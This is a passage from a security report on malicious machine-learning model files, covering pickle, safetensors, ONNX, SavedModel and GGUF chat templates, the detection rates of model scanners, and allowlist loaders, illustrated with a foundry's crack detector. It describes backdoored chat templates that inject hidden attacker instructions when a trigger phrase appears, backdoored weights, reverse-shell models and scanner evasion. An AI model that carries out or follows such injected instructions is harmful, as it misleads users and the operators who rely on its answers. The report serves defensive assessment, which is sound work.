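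This risk is much smaller than pickle's, because it depends on a bug that an update can fix, and an exploit may work only on particular versions of the program. Independent auditors have reviewed safetensors, and its main library is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors of this kind. Safetensors stores weights without the computation graph, so the engineer has to get the code for the graph elsewhere. If that code comes from an unknown repository, loading the model can again run an attacker's code.

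### Code that runs when the model is used

An engineer might open a new model on an isolated computer, see nothing suspicious and send it to the plant. This test would miss code that runs only when the model processes an input.

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, stores models in the SavedModel format, which contains the graph and the weights. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) rates it as safer than pickle because it does not support running arbitrary Python code directly. But some TensorFlow operations read and write files, and a graph can include them. Digregorio and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which TensorFlow models used such functions to access files and the network while making predictions. In the foundry, such a model would do this on the plant server each time the camera photographed a casting.

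Digregorio and colleagues conclude that SavedModel allows arbitrary code execution by design. This is compatible with the more favourable rating, because a model that can write files may be able to alter a program or start-up script that the server later runs. TensorFlow's developers describe the format as insecure for untrusted models, so they are unlikely to issue a fix. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that used either SavedModel or ONNX.

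ONNX is an exchange format for moving models between machine-learning libraries. Its graphs use a limited set of standard operators, and a runtime can add custom ones from an external library. The ONNX file contains only the custom operator's name, while the code is in the external library, which somebody must install separately. An attacker therefore has to get the engineer to accept two files, and the second is an ordinary program. Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution unlikely in ONNX because its operators are limited.

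ONNX's own Python package has had a different sort of flaw, which let a malicious model read other files on the computer. A large ONNX model may keep its weights in a separate file, and in versions of the package up to 1.15, the model could point to a file outside its own folder. The flaw was published in February 2024 as CVE-2024-27318, and version 1.16 fixed it. The developers had already tried to fix it once, after a report catalogued as CVE-2022-25882.

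### Chat templates

A plant might also use a language model to answer technicians' questions about maintenance manuals. The model needs each conversation in a particular layout, with markers that separate the operator's standing instructions from the technician's question. A chat template is a small program that produces this layout. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language also used to generate web pages, and they run every time someone sends the model a message. A GGUF file contains both the template and the model's weights.

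A malicious template can execute commands on the host computer if the program running it doesn't restrict what it can do. The llama-cpp-python package had this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, which became public in May 2024. Version 0.2.72 fixed it by restricting templates.

A confined template can still change the model's input. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes templates that insert an attacker's instruction just before the message, hidden from the user. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a template that behaves exactly like the original unless the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase. The template then puts the attacker's instruction at the top, ahead of the operator's own. The change takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that may be hundreds of lines long.

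Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 language models and four programs for running them. When the phrase appeared, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without the phrase, accuracy did not measurably fall. At the plant, an altered template could make the assistant give a slightly wrong tightening torque whenever a question mentioned a certain pump. The weights would be identical to the publisher's, so testing them for backdoors would find nothing.

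Limiting what templates can do on the computer does not stop this attack, because inserting text is what templates normally do. Fogel and colleagues reported the attack to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running language models locally, but neither had promised a fix when the paper appeared. A user can compare a downloaded template with the one in the original publisher's repository. This works well for unmodified models, but it would also flag the legitimate changes that many organisations make to their templates. In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough that a hub could have people read them all.

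### The formats compared

The table lists the main formats and the two cases in which code comes with the model. The defaults for Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch are those recorded in 2025 by Digregorio et al. and Kellas et al., plus any later fixes the papers mention.

| Format | Code or data | What can execute, and when | Default of the main loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pickle, including Joblib files | Code | Any function that Python can import, on loading | No restriction |
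| PyTorch files (.pt, .pth) | Code, as pickle | The same | From version 2.6, only functions on a short list |
| Keras (.keras) | Data, plus Python bytecode if the model has a Lambda layer that stores it | The stored function, on loading | Safe mode refuses it |
| Keras HDF5 (.h5) | The same | The same | Safe mode refuses it from version 3.11.3 |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data, including a graph | Operations that read or write files, when the model runs | No restriction |
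| ONNX | Data, usually including a graph | Custom operators, when the model runs, if someone has installed their library | Standard operators only |
| Safetensors | Data | Nothing, unless the loader has an error | No setting needed |
| GGUF | Data and, for chat models, a template | The template, at every message; other code only if the loader has an error | The template runs; llama-cpp-python confines it from version 0.2.72 |
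| Python files in a model's repository | Code | The files, on loading | Transformers runs them only if the user agrees |

PyTorch's change in version 2.6 matters most for the foundry because so many image models are PyTorch files. It protects only users who have version 2.6 or later and keep its default setting. Some libraries turn that setting off because their models would not load otherwise.

### How many models still use pickle

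In the newest count, Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle in 929 of them, or 9.3%. Those repositories contained 9,544 pickle-based files, and their publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular repository had 7.2 million downloads a month.

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found a much higher share, with pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure a fall in pickle's share over time, because Kellas and colleagues counted repositories of any age and Qin and colleagues counted only new ones. Kellas and colleagues also went by file extensions, while Qin and colleagues used Hugging Face's scan results and checked the files that had no scan results. Still, the lower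 figure suggests that people who publish new models now mostly choose other formats. An engineer who picks a well-established model from a few years ago is more likely to get a pickle file.

Download counts look more alarming but are harder to interpret. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), citing a longitudinal study of Hugging Face, reports that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Most of these repositories also offered the same model in safetensors, so a user who downloads from one may never open the pickle. In Kellas and colleagues' data, repositories with only pickle models had over 400 million downloads a month. This figure better indicates how often people had no alternative, although automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same model probably inflate it.

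Converting a pickle to safetensors removes the instructions from the new copy. But conversion normally requires loading the pickle first, which would run any malicious code in it. The foundry's engineer could therefore send a clean file to the plant server from a workstation that an attacker already controls.

### Why SR 3.2 covers these files

A pickle file that runs an attacker's command falls under SR 3.2 no matter how an assessor classifies the model's weights, because the command itself is malicious code.

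A pickled model can carry code alongside its weights, much as a spreadsheet can carry a macro, a small program that runs when someone opens the document, alongside its figures. Plants have dealt with such spreadsheets before, and nobody exempts an infected one from virus protection because the rest of it is figures. The same reasoning applies to a pickled model.

Some of the usual technical measures work poorly against pickle. Data Execution Prevention, which keeps the processor from running data as code, can hinder an attack on a faulty GGUF loader. It has no effect on a pickle, because Python interprets the file's bytes and the processor never runs them directly. An allowlist of programs is also weak, because Python must be on it for the inspection program to work, so the operating system lets Python start as usual. The list might still block a second program that the pickle tries to launch.

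The case is less clear-cut for a SavedModel that writes files, but an assessor should still count it as malicious code. Its graph includes an operation that overwrites a file on the server, so a supplier would be wrong to argue that the graph only describes arithmetic. An assessor should also count an altered chat template, because it is a program with a condition and an action that an attacker added, even though it only produces text.

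Where the file first runs may be a bigger obstacle than the definition. A pickle from the hub would run first on the engineer's workstation, which SR 3.2 does not cover if it is outside the control system's boundary. Code in the pickle would have access there to the training photographs, the engineer's passwords and the next model due to go to the plant.

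## How reliably do scanners find malicious model files?

Before loading a downloaded pickle file, the foundry's engineer can use a scanner that reads the file's instructions without running them and reports any that look dangerous. In published tests, the most widely used scanners caught most known malicious files but also flagged harmless ones. Malicious models are so rare on public hubs that nearly all scanner alerts there are false.

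### How scanners judge a file

A typical scanner translates the pickle into a list of instructions and picks out the ones that import a function. In the previous section's file that printed "crack", it would find only Python's print function. The scanner then compares each imported function with a denylist of dangerous functions, an allowlist of safe ones, or both.

ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, relies mainly on a denylist, so a file passes if none of its functions is on the list. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and flags anything not on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face built with Microsoft according to the scanner vendor JFrog, uses both kinds of list. If a function is on neither, PickleScan leaves the decision to the user. Liu and colleagues point out that users often lack the expertise to make it.

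A denylist is never complete. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), a really effective one would have to cover virtually every Python library, so the company gave Fickling an allowlist instead. An allowlist can cause false alarms, because machine-learning libraries use many functions of their own to rebuild their models, and any function missing from the list triggers an alert.

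The same function can also be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Python's getattr, for example, fetches part of an object by name. Image models built with the popular YOLO software use it to reassemble their detection layers, but an attacker could use it to reach a dangerous function. Qin and colleagues found that ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all raised alerts on 21 harmless files, most of them YOLO models that used getattr in the ordinary way. A foundry looking for an image model could easily download such a file.

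Some newer tools therefore examine how a file uses its functions. DITTO, a scanner by Qin and colleagues, works through the file's instructions but replaces each risky function with a placeholder instead of running it. It then passes the relevant steps to a language model, which checks whether they look like a normal part of rebuilding a model. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes a similar change in the company's commercial scanners, which now examine the paths the code could take.

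*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs a model on an isolated machine and records its requests to the operating system. It raises an alert only if the requests match one of 195 harmful patterns. In one pattern, the model reads a private key, connects to an outside computer and sends data over that connection.

Scanners also differ in the formats they can read. PickleScan and Fickling handle pickle-based files, while ModelScan also reads some Keras and TensorFlow formats. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine file types, including GGUF, that Xray, the company's commercial scanner, can read.

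### Scanning on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program, checks every file at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. A separate check extracts the imports from each pickle file and displays them on the site, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. Scanners from JFrog and Protect AI also examine the files.

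Ordinary antivirus products can process model files but seem to be poor at identifying malicious ones. They look largely for signatures of known malware, which a malicious pickle need not contain. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports results for four demonstration files that run commands on loading. ClamAV flagged none of them. VirusTotal, which submits a file to many antivirus engines at once, produced a single alert, from one engine out of 77. Hugging Face's pickle check flagged three of the four.

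Four files are a tiny sample, and some of the commands in them were trivial (one created an empty file), so an antivirus company might reasonably ignore such files. Still, a supplier who relies only on an antivirus product has little evidence that it would detect a malicious pickle file.

Digregorio and colleagues found that Hugging Face displays the most severe label any of its scanners gives a file. This is cautious, but it lets one scanner's mistake mark a file. The researchers saw two of the scanners flag Keras models whose Lambda layers were harmless. JFrog warns its customers that its own findings and Hugging Face's label can disagree in either direction. The underlying difficulty, which Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* acknowledges, is that code inside a model file is not always malicious.

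Qin and colleagues looked up the labels of 8,859 pickle-based files in popular new repositories. Hugging Face had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as "caution" and 21 as "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Because a third of the files were marked "caution", users will probably learn to ignore that label too.

Another 685 pickle-based files had no valid scan result. They also proved harmless, but the lack of a warning did not mean they had passed a scan. According to Hugging Face, a file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

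### Malicious models on public hubs

Reports about model hubs use "malicious" for different kinds of files, such as those that steal passwords and security researchers' demonstrations that print a message to show that worse code could have run. Both are unsafe to load because they run code that the user did not ask for, but only the first kind does harm.

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) covered nearly all of Hugging Face, analysing 705,991 model repositories, of which 133,058 were empty. The first filter picked out 3,960 risky function calls, layers and operations. Of these, 3,775 were uses of getattr, and the researchers found no malicious use among them.

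They then traced what the suspicious code did, for example whether it read information about the computer and sent it to an outside server, and reviewed the results by hand. This left 91 malicious models, or about one for every 6,300 non-empty repositories. The malicious code was in pickle or a closely related format in 76 of them, and in Keras Lambda layers in the other 15.

Some of the 91 were proofs of concept, so the number of real attacks was lower, but the two can be hard to tell apart. One user had uploaded 10 models marked "for research use", with a warning not to download them, but the models opened a reverse shell to servers in Sri Lanka, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. A reverse shell is a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's computer.

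The code in one of those models resembled code in baller423/goober2, a repository that JFrog had exposed in early 2024. Press headlines at the time reported more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. A year later, the security company ReversingLabs reported further malicious models on the site. Both companies showed that attackers were using the site, but calculating a rate from such discoveries also requires the number of models scanned.

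A malicious model can also arrive inside a software package. In 2025, ReversingLabs reported such packages on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. A model hub's scanners never examine these models, and Pradhan and colleagues note that PyPI has no automated security vetting of its own.

ModelTracer, an earlier tool that monitors a model's requests to the operating system while the model loads, found 14 malicious models among 12,793, according to Pradhan and colleagues. Ali and Case report that 84% of the models ModelTracer flagged were false alarms.

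The latest counts are from Ali and Case, who scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026 to Hugging Face (105,000), Alibaba's ModelScope (30,000) and Kaggle (10,000). ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models scanned there. Ali and Case class only two of the 41 as real-world malware. By 19 August they had scanned 224,164 more models and found another 105 malicious ones, two of them real-world malware.

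That makes four confirmed pieces of real-world malware in about 329,000 Hugging Face models, or one in 82,000. The overall rate of malicious models is higher than Zhao and colleagues found. This does not show that attacks have become more common, because Ali and Case used a different method and examined new uploads, some of which Hugging Face would later remove.

These files are rare but can still do harm. One of the four was labeled as a version of the language model Qwen2 and opened a reverse shell when loaded. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners detected it in that time. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes, while a model of that kind needs about 300 megabytes of weights, so its size was a reason for suspicion.

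Another of the four had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, though automated systems probably made many of these.

### Tests on files of known status

A hub scan shows how many malicious models a tool found, but not how many it missed. To measure that, researchers need files already sorted into harmless and malicious. Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless pickle-based models and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing. Ali and Case later ran more scanners on the same files. Qin and colleagues built a larger set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, which includes most of the earlier one.

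In the table, ModelAudit is another scanner that reads files without running them. The percentages for the larger set leave out any file that a scanner failed to read.

| Scanner | How it decides | Smaller set: malicious files caught | Smaller set: harmless files flagged | Larger set: malicious files caught | Larger set: harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly a denylist | 75 of 84 (89.3%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 91.6% | 4.9% |
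| PickleScan | Denylist and allowlist | 79 of 84 (94.0%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 100% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 2 of 84 (2.4%) | 252 of 252 (100%) | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and known flaws | 82 of 84 (97.6%) | 91 of 252 (36.1%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelTracer | Watches the model load | 44 of 84 (52.4%) | None | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Watches the model load and run | 47 of 84 (56.0%) | None | Not tested | Not tested |
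| DITTO | A language model judges the risky steps | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0.7% |

ModelScan's results are the most consistent. It caught about nine in ten malicious files and flagged about one in 20 harmless ones. But it could read only 833 of the 1,051 files in the larger set. Its error rate there implies that it read 83 of the 92 malicious files and marked seven of those as safe. If the nine it could not read also count as missed, it missed 16 of the 92.

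PickleScan's false alarm rate differs widely between the two tests. The choice of harmless files must be part of the reason, because Qin and colleagues included the 21 that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled unsafe and the 685 without a scan result. Plant operators would therefore learn more from running a scanner on the kinds of model they use than from either published rate.

The two tests also differ on how many malicious files Fickling catches. Ali and Case found that it could not read PyTorch's archive files and crashed on some instructions, but in Qin and colleagues' test it read nearly everything. In both tests it flagged nearly every harmless model, so an alert would give the engineer little evidence that a model is malicious.

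ModelShield's low detection rate partly reflects disagreement about what counts as malicious. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 did nothing harmful when run, and 16 of those only printed text. A plant might still want to know about them, since they run code that doesn't belong in a model. Ali and Case accept this and recommend using ModelShield together with a scanner that reads the file.

Some of ModelShield's other misses matter more for industry. It missed four files that attacked Windows, which many plant computers run, because ModelShield runs on Linux, where their code had no effect. It missed five more because the test machine lacked software packages they needed, and it caught all five once the researchers installed the packages. It could also miss code that waits for a certain date or input, because it records only what happens during the test.

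DITTO has the best results in the table, although Qin and colleagues tested their own tool on their own set of files. The results also depend on which language model makes the judgement. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with the small model GPT-4.1-nano and made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The default model sometimes described a file as harmless in its reasoning and then labelled it malicious. An assessor who wants a repeatable test may find this hard to accept.

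Scanners do better on malicious models that have been public for some time. Pradhan and colleagues ran several tools on 85 samples from Zhao and colleagues' collection, and PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84. The test favors both tools because their developers have had since 2024 to add the functions in those samples to their lists. It especially favors ModelScan, which Zhao and colleagues had used with Fickling for the first stage of their search.

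Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in spring 2026, ModelScan caught 12, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. This sample is also biased, because it includes only models that ModelShield detected. Even so, ModelScan's denylist is a weak defence against new attacks, since it catches nearly all of the older samples but only 29% of the recent ones.

An attacker can also test a file on the public scanners before uploading it. In one series of tests in 2025, 89% of Liu and colleagues' attacks got past even the best-performing scanner. NVIDIA, Keras, Protect AI and PickleScan acknowledged the findings, and Protect AI's bounty programme paid $6,000 for them. In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues reported that their most successful attack had a 63% evasion rate across scanners, and they wrote patches for two of the defences they tested.

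### Why most alerts are false

The share of alerts that are real depends on how common malicious files are, as well as on the scanner. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10 of 10,000 model files are malicious, and that a scanner catches 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It then raises

0.90 × 10 = 9 correct alerts

0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9, or about 100, false alerts

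That gives about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real. A flagged file therefore has roughly an 8% chance of being malicious, even though the scanner correctly passes 99% of the harmless files. The scanner also passes 9,891 files, one of which is malicious.

The example assumes better scanner performance than most of the measurements show. With ModelScan's rates from the smaller test, 89.3% detection and 6.3% false positives, the same 10,000 files would produce about 640 alerts, still with only 9 real ones. Ali and Case ran the four scanners that only read files (ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit) on 10,000 Hugging Face models. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, and a manual check confirmed 8 as malicious, or about one in 70. ModelShield caught five of those eight.

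A clean result is still useful. In the illustration, it lowers the chance that a file is malicious from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900. This assumes that the attacker did not first test the file against the same scanner. If the attacker did, a clean result is much weaker evidence that the file is safe.

The foundry is in an easier position than a hub because its engineer downloads perhaps a handful of models a year and has time to investigate every alert. Often the simplest response is to use the safetensors version of the same model, if there is one. But if the foundry uses YOLO models and its scanner flags getattr every time, the engineer will soon get used to dismissing the warning, even when it is correct.

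### What a scan shows for "detect" in SR 3.2

The public summaries of SR 3.2 give no minimum detection rate, and conventional antivirus programs also miss some malware. A scanner that reads the plant's model formats can therefore reasonably count as a mechanism for detecting malicious code. An assessor can ask the supplier which formats the scanner covers and what happens to a file it cannot read. Given how many files ModelScan failed to read, it is sensible to treat an unreadable file as a failed scan and keep it out of the plant.

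Hugging Face's scan does not meet the plant's requirement, because it runs outside the control system and does not cover the files that the engineer produces by fine-tuning and converting the model. Russ McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, advises scanning every model before deployment, in case someone has tampered with it in storage. The natural place for the foundry to do this is the gateway into the control network.

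The rest of the clause applies to a model scanner much as it does to an antivirus program. The plant needs a way to bring updated lists into a network that may have no internet connection. From SL 2, host devices must also report versions, and those reports would have to include the lists. Alerts have to reach someone who can tell a harmless YOLO model from a malicious one, which few control-room operators could do.

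The owner can safely test the scanner and its alarm with a pickle that calls a function on the scanner's denylist but only prints a word, checking that the scanner stops the file and that the alarm arrives. Hugging Face's documentation takes its examples from a similar source, a repository named after the EICAR antivirus test file. The test would show that the scanner is running and connected to the alarm system, but not how many real attacks the scanner would catch.

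A scanner of this kind checks which functions a file imports and calls. It doesn't check the weights, because it has no list of good and bad numbers to compare them with. Suppose the foundry has two copies of its crack detector, both saved as pickles by the same program, and an attacker has trained one to pass castings that have a chalk mark on them. Both files import the same functions in the same order, so the scanner gives them the same result. Both would also pass the scan if they were saved as safetensors files.

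Running the model, as ModelShield does, would not help either. The tool feeds an image model random pictures, which would almost certainly not contain the chalk mark. Even if one did, the backdoored model would only output a lower score, and it would make the same requests to the operating system as the sound one. Testing for backdoors requires separate tools that examine the model's weights or answers.

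## Can a loader refuse everything it has not been told to allow?

A loader can refuse every function that is not on an allowlist, even one that has never been used in an attack, whereas a scanner passes a model file unless it finds something wrong with it. In published tests, allowlist loaders stopped every malicious pickle, but they also refused many legitimate models, and some have had flaws that let an attacker bypass the list.

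Plants already use program allowlists, which suit control-room computers that run the same few programs for years. A pickle file gets past such a list because its instructions run inside Python, which the list has to permit. Stopping it requires an allowlist of the functions a file may call while it loads.

Kellas and colleagues examined the nine malicious files that the scanner ModelScan missed in their tests. ModelScan missed five of them because they called functions that were not on its denylist. Loaders with an allowlist refused the same five files because those functions were not on the allowlist either.

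### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch has offered such a loader, called weights-only loading, since 2022. At first users had to switch it on. From version 2.4, PyTorch warned them that it would become the default. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced the new default for the nightly builds, the daily test versions, in November 2024. Ordinary users got the change with version 2.6 in January 2025.

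The loader still follows the pickle's instructions, but a file can use only a short list of functions and classes. According to PyTorch, the list covers what is needed to rebuild a table of named weight arrays, plus some other simple types, and the loader is not allowed to import anything while it reads the file. In Debian's copy of the source code, *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the list includes PyTorch's own functions for rebuilding arrays and a few ordinary Python containers.

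The small pickle that printed "crack" would fail at its first instruction, GLOBAL, which names Python's print function. The loader does not find that name on its list, so it stops with an error before reaching REDUCE, the instruction that would have called the function.

An owner can add to the allowlist with PyTorch's add_safe_globals function, and a file can then call whatever the owner has added. According to a comment in the code, users should first check that the addition is safe with a file from any source. Few engineers are equipped to make that judgment, which the list was meant to make unnecessary.

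### Flaws in the loaders

A flaw made public in April 2025, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run commands even with PyTorch's weights-only loading switched on. Ji'an Zhou found it. According to the advisory, as copied in CERT.dk's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), PyTorch's documentation had called this setting safe, so people who knew the dangers of pickle had chosen it for that reason. The entry in the OSV database of software flaws, *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434*, the flaw affected all PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

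The list itself was apparently sound, but the loading function did not check some files against it. A user on PyTorch's developer forum linked the fix to a change that stops the function from passing files to the separate TorchScript loader when weights-only loading is on. TorchScript is a PyTorch format that stores program code along with the weights.

vLLM, a program for running language models, had switched on weights-only loading to fix a flaw of its own that malicious models could exploit. Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* reproduces a later advisory, according to which this fix did not work with any PyTorch version before 2.6.0.

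In January 2026 another flaw in weights-only loading, CVE-2026-24747, became public. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the loader did not properly check the pickle's instructions or its description of the stored arrays, so a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists two of Debian's PyTorch packages as vulnerable, including version 2.6.0. An engineer who installed 2.6 for its safer default and then froze the version, as plants often do, would still have the flaw.

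Keras's safe mode had a similar problem. An attacker could bypass it by using an older file format or by giving a function's name in place of a layer's. The developers later fixed both flaws.

An update fixes each of these flaws, so a supplier who relies on a restricted loader should state the loader's version as well as its setting. The plant also needs a way to update the loader, as SR 3.2 requires for any protection mechanism.

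### Legitimate models that the list refuses

The usual objection to a short list is that it blocks harmless models. Kellas and colleagues studied popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models. Of the 1,426 they could check, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that PyTorch would refuse under its default list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. All the refusals were due to only 36 functions and classes, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

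Flair, a text-analysis library, is among those that switch the protection off for this reason. Its loading function uses the unrestricted loader regardless of PyTorch's default.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to avoid this choice by giving each library its own list. Before any model arrives, PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting from the model's class, which is the template Python uses to build the model. It records the types of the model's parts, then the types of their parts, and so on until it finds no new types. If a class has its own method for rebuilding its objects from a pickle, PickleBall adds the function that method uses.

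This produces one list of what a file may import and a much shorter one of what it may call. For the image library YOLOv11, the first list had 1,816 entries and the second had 61. The YOLOv11 models in the tests imported only 63 items and called only 11, so the lists allow more than those models used, but far less than everything Python can reach.

When a model loads, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle loader and enforces both lists. If the file imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes an inert stand-in and raises an error only if the model later uses it. Models can therefore still load when they contain leftovers from training that aren't needed to inspect castings, such as the training program's settings.

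The researchers tested PickleBall on the 252 harmless and 84 malicious files they had also used to test scanners. The harmless models came from 16 libraries, and a model counted as loaded only if it ran without an error and gave the same output as with the ordinary loader. PickleBall and weights-only loading both blocked all 84 malicious files, while both scanners in the comparison missed some. The results for PickleBall and weights-only loading on the harmless models were as follows.

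| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by weights-only loading | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

The totals depend heavily on which libraries the researchers included. Weights-only loading accepted every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall's 79.8% is too optimistic for a foundry that wants a YOLO model, because PickleBall loaded only 19 of the 63 YOLO models. The cause is a fairly trivial mismatch in names, such as a component that appears as models.common.Conv in some files but as yolov5.models.common.Conv in PickleBall's list. Further engineering could probably fix this.

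The perfect score on malicious files also calls for some caution. Of the 84 files, scanners had already found 82 on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. All of them called functions that don't belong in a model. A more careful attacker might build an attack entirely from permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not claim that PickleBall would stop one.

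PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to write a library's lists and slowed loading by a median of 1.75%. However, the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them, which is more work than most plant engineers would want to take on.

Refusals are a serious problem for a library with millions of users, but less so for the foundry, which chooses only a few models a year. Its engineer would normally meet a refusal while installing a model, when no castings depend on it, and could look for another version. Upgrading PyTorch is riskier. PyTorch describes the new default as a change that breaks compatibility, so an inspection program that ran on version 2.5 might not start on version 2.6. The upgrade is worth trying on a spare computer first.

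Worse, the engineer may clear the error by adding the refused function to the list. With a YOLO file, that function might be getattr, which a malicious file may then be able to use to reach functions the list was meant to block.

### Safetensors

A loader for safetensors files needs no list of permitted functions because the files contain no instructions that could call a function. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes give the length of the JSON header, which can be up to 100 megabytes and may include plain-text notes. The weights fill the rest of the file.

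Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows an entry from the header of GPT-2, an early language model. It describes an array named h.10.ln_1.weight, which has 768 numbers of 32 bits, or four bytes, each. The array starts at byte 223,154,176 of the data and ends just before byte 223,157,248. A loader can check that these figures agree:

768 × 4 = 3,072

223,157,248 − 223,154,176 = 3,072

The loader then copies those 3,072 bytes into an array and goes on to the next entry. The arrays must fill the data part of the file with no gaps.

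That last rule is partly the result of a security review that Hugging Face and two partners commissioned in 2023. Two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week on the code. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) lists ten findings, none of high severity. The most notable was that the loader accepted files with extra data appended. An attacker could therefore make one file that was valid in two formats, for example a clean model in safetensors and a backdoored one in Keras. Two programs could open the same file and get different models. The reviewers made several such files and hid them inside the PDF of their report, which also opens as a ZIP archive.

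The loader now rejects files with extra data at the end. Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings, some only by improving the documentation. It withdrew its fix for the tenth, which concerned empty arrays, because PyTorch produces them and existing models would have stopped loading.

The loader still does not check the numbers themselves. They may include NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. If a weight in the foundry's crack detector were NaN, every score could become NaN too. A computer never counts NaN as greater than another number, so the controller would never push a casting off the belt. An acceptance test with a few cracked castings would reveal this.

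Safetensors has become much more common since the review. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes it as the default format for distributing models on the hub, and the safetensors developers are working with PyTorch's to make it available within PyTorch. For a new model, the foundry's engineer can often require safetensors without losing anything.

Safetensors leaves out the computation graph, the preprocessing and the meaning of each output, and the files that supply them can reintroduce the risk of malicious code. In July 2026, the security company Zafran published three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that a crafted repository could run its own code without the user's consent, which the trust_remote_code setting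 is supposed to prevent.

An allowlist of repositories can also help. PyTorch Hub used to run code from unknown repositories after only a warning. According to NewReleases' *pypi torch 2.11.0*, a copy of the release notes, it now asks the user to confirm before running code from a repository that is not on the trusted list. This protects users only if they read the prompt before agreeing.

### Converting old files

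If a model exists only as a pickle, an engineer has to open the pickle to get the weights out. The engineer can try weights-only loading first, in an up-to-date version of PyTorch, and if that works, save the weights as safetensors without using the unrestricted loader. The conversion script that came with safetensors loaded pickles without restriction. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended that the script try weights-only loading first, but Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step instead.

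The sponsors' summary of the review, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, says that the reviewers found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That fairly describes the safetensors loader, but the conversion script could run an attacker's code. The reviewers left the severity of that finding undetermined because they did not know how Hugging Face used the script.

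Hugging Face was running the script as a public service. Its *Convert weights to safetensors* page explains that the service downloads a pickle from the hub, converts it and proposes the new file to the repository's owner. The older *Diffusers documentation* assured users that anything harmful in the pickle would affect the hub and not their own computers.

Nine months after the review, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024) described an attack on this service. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models, put code into a PyTorch file and submitted the file for conversion. The converter normally rejected any result that differed in size from the original by more than 1%, so the code first replaced the function that made this check. The code then sent a request from the service to an outside computer.

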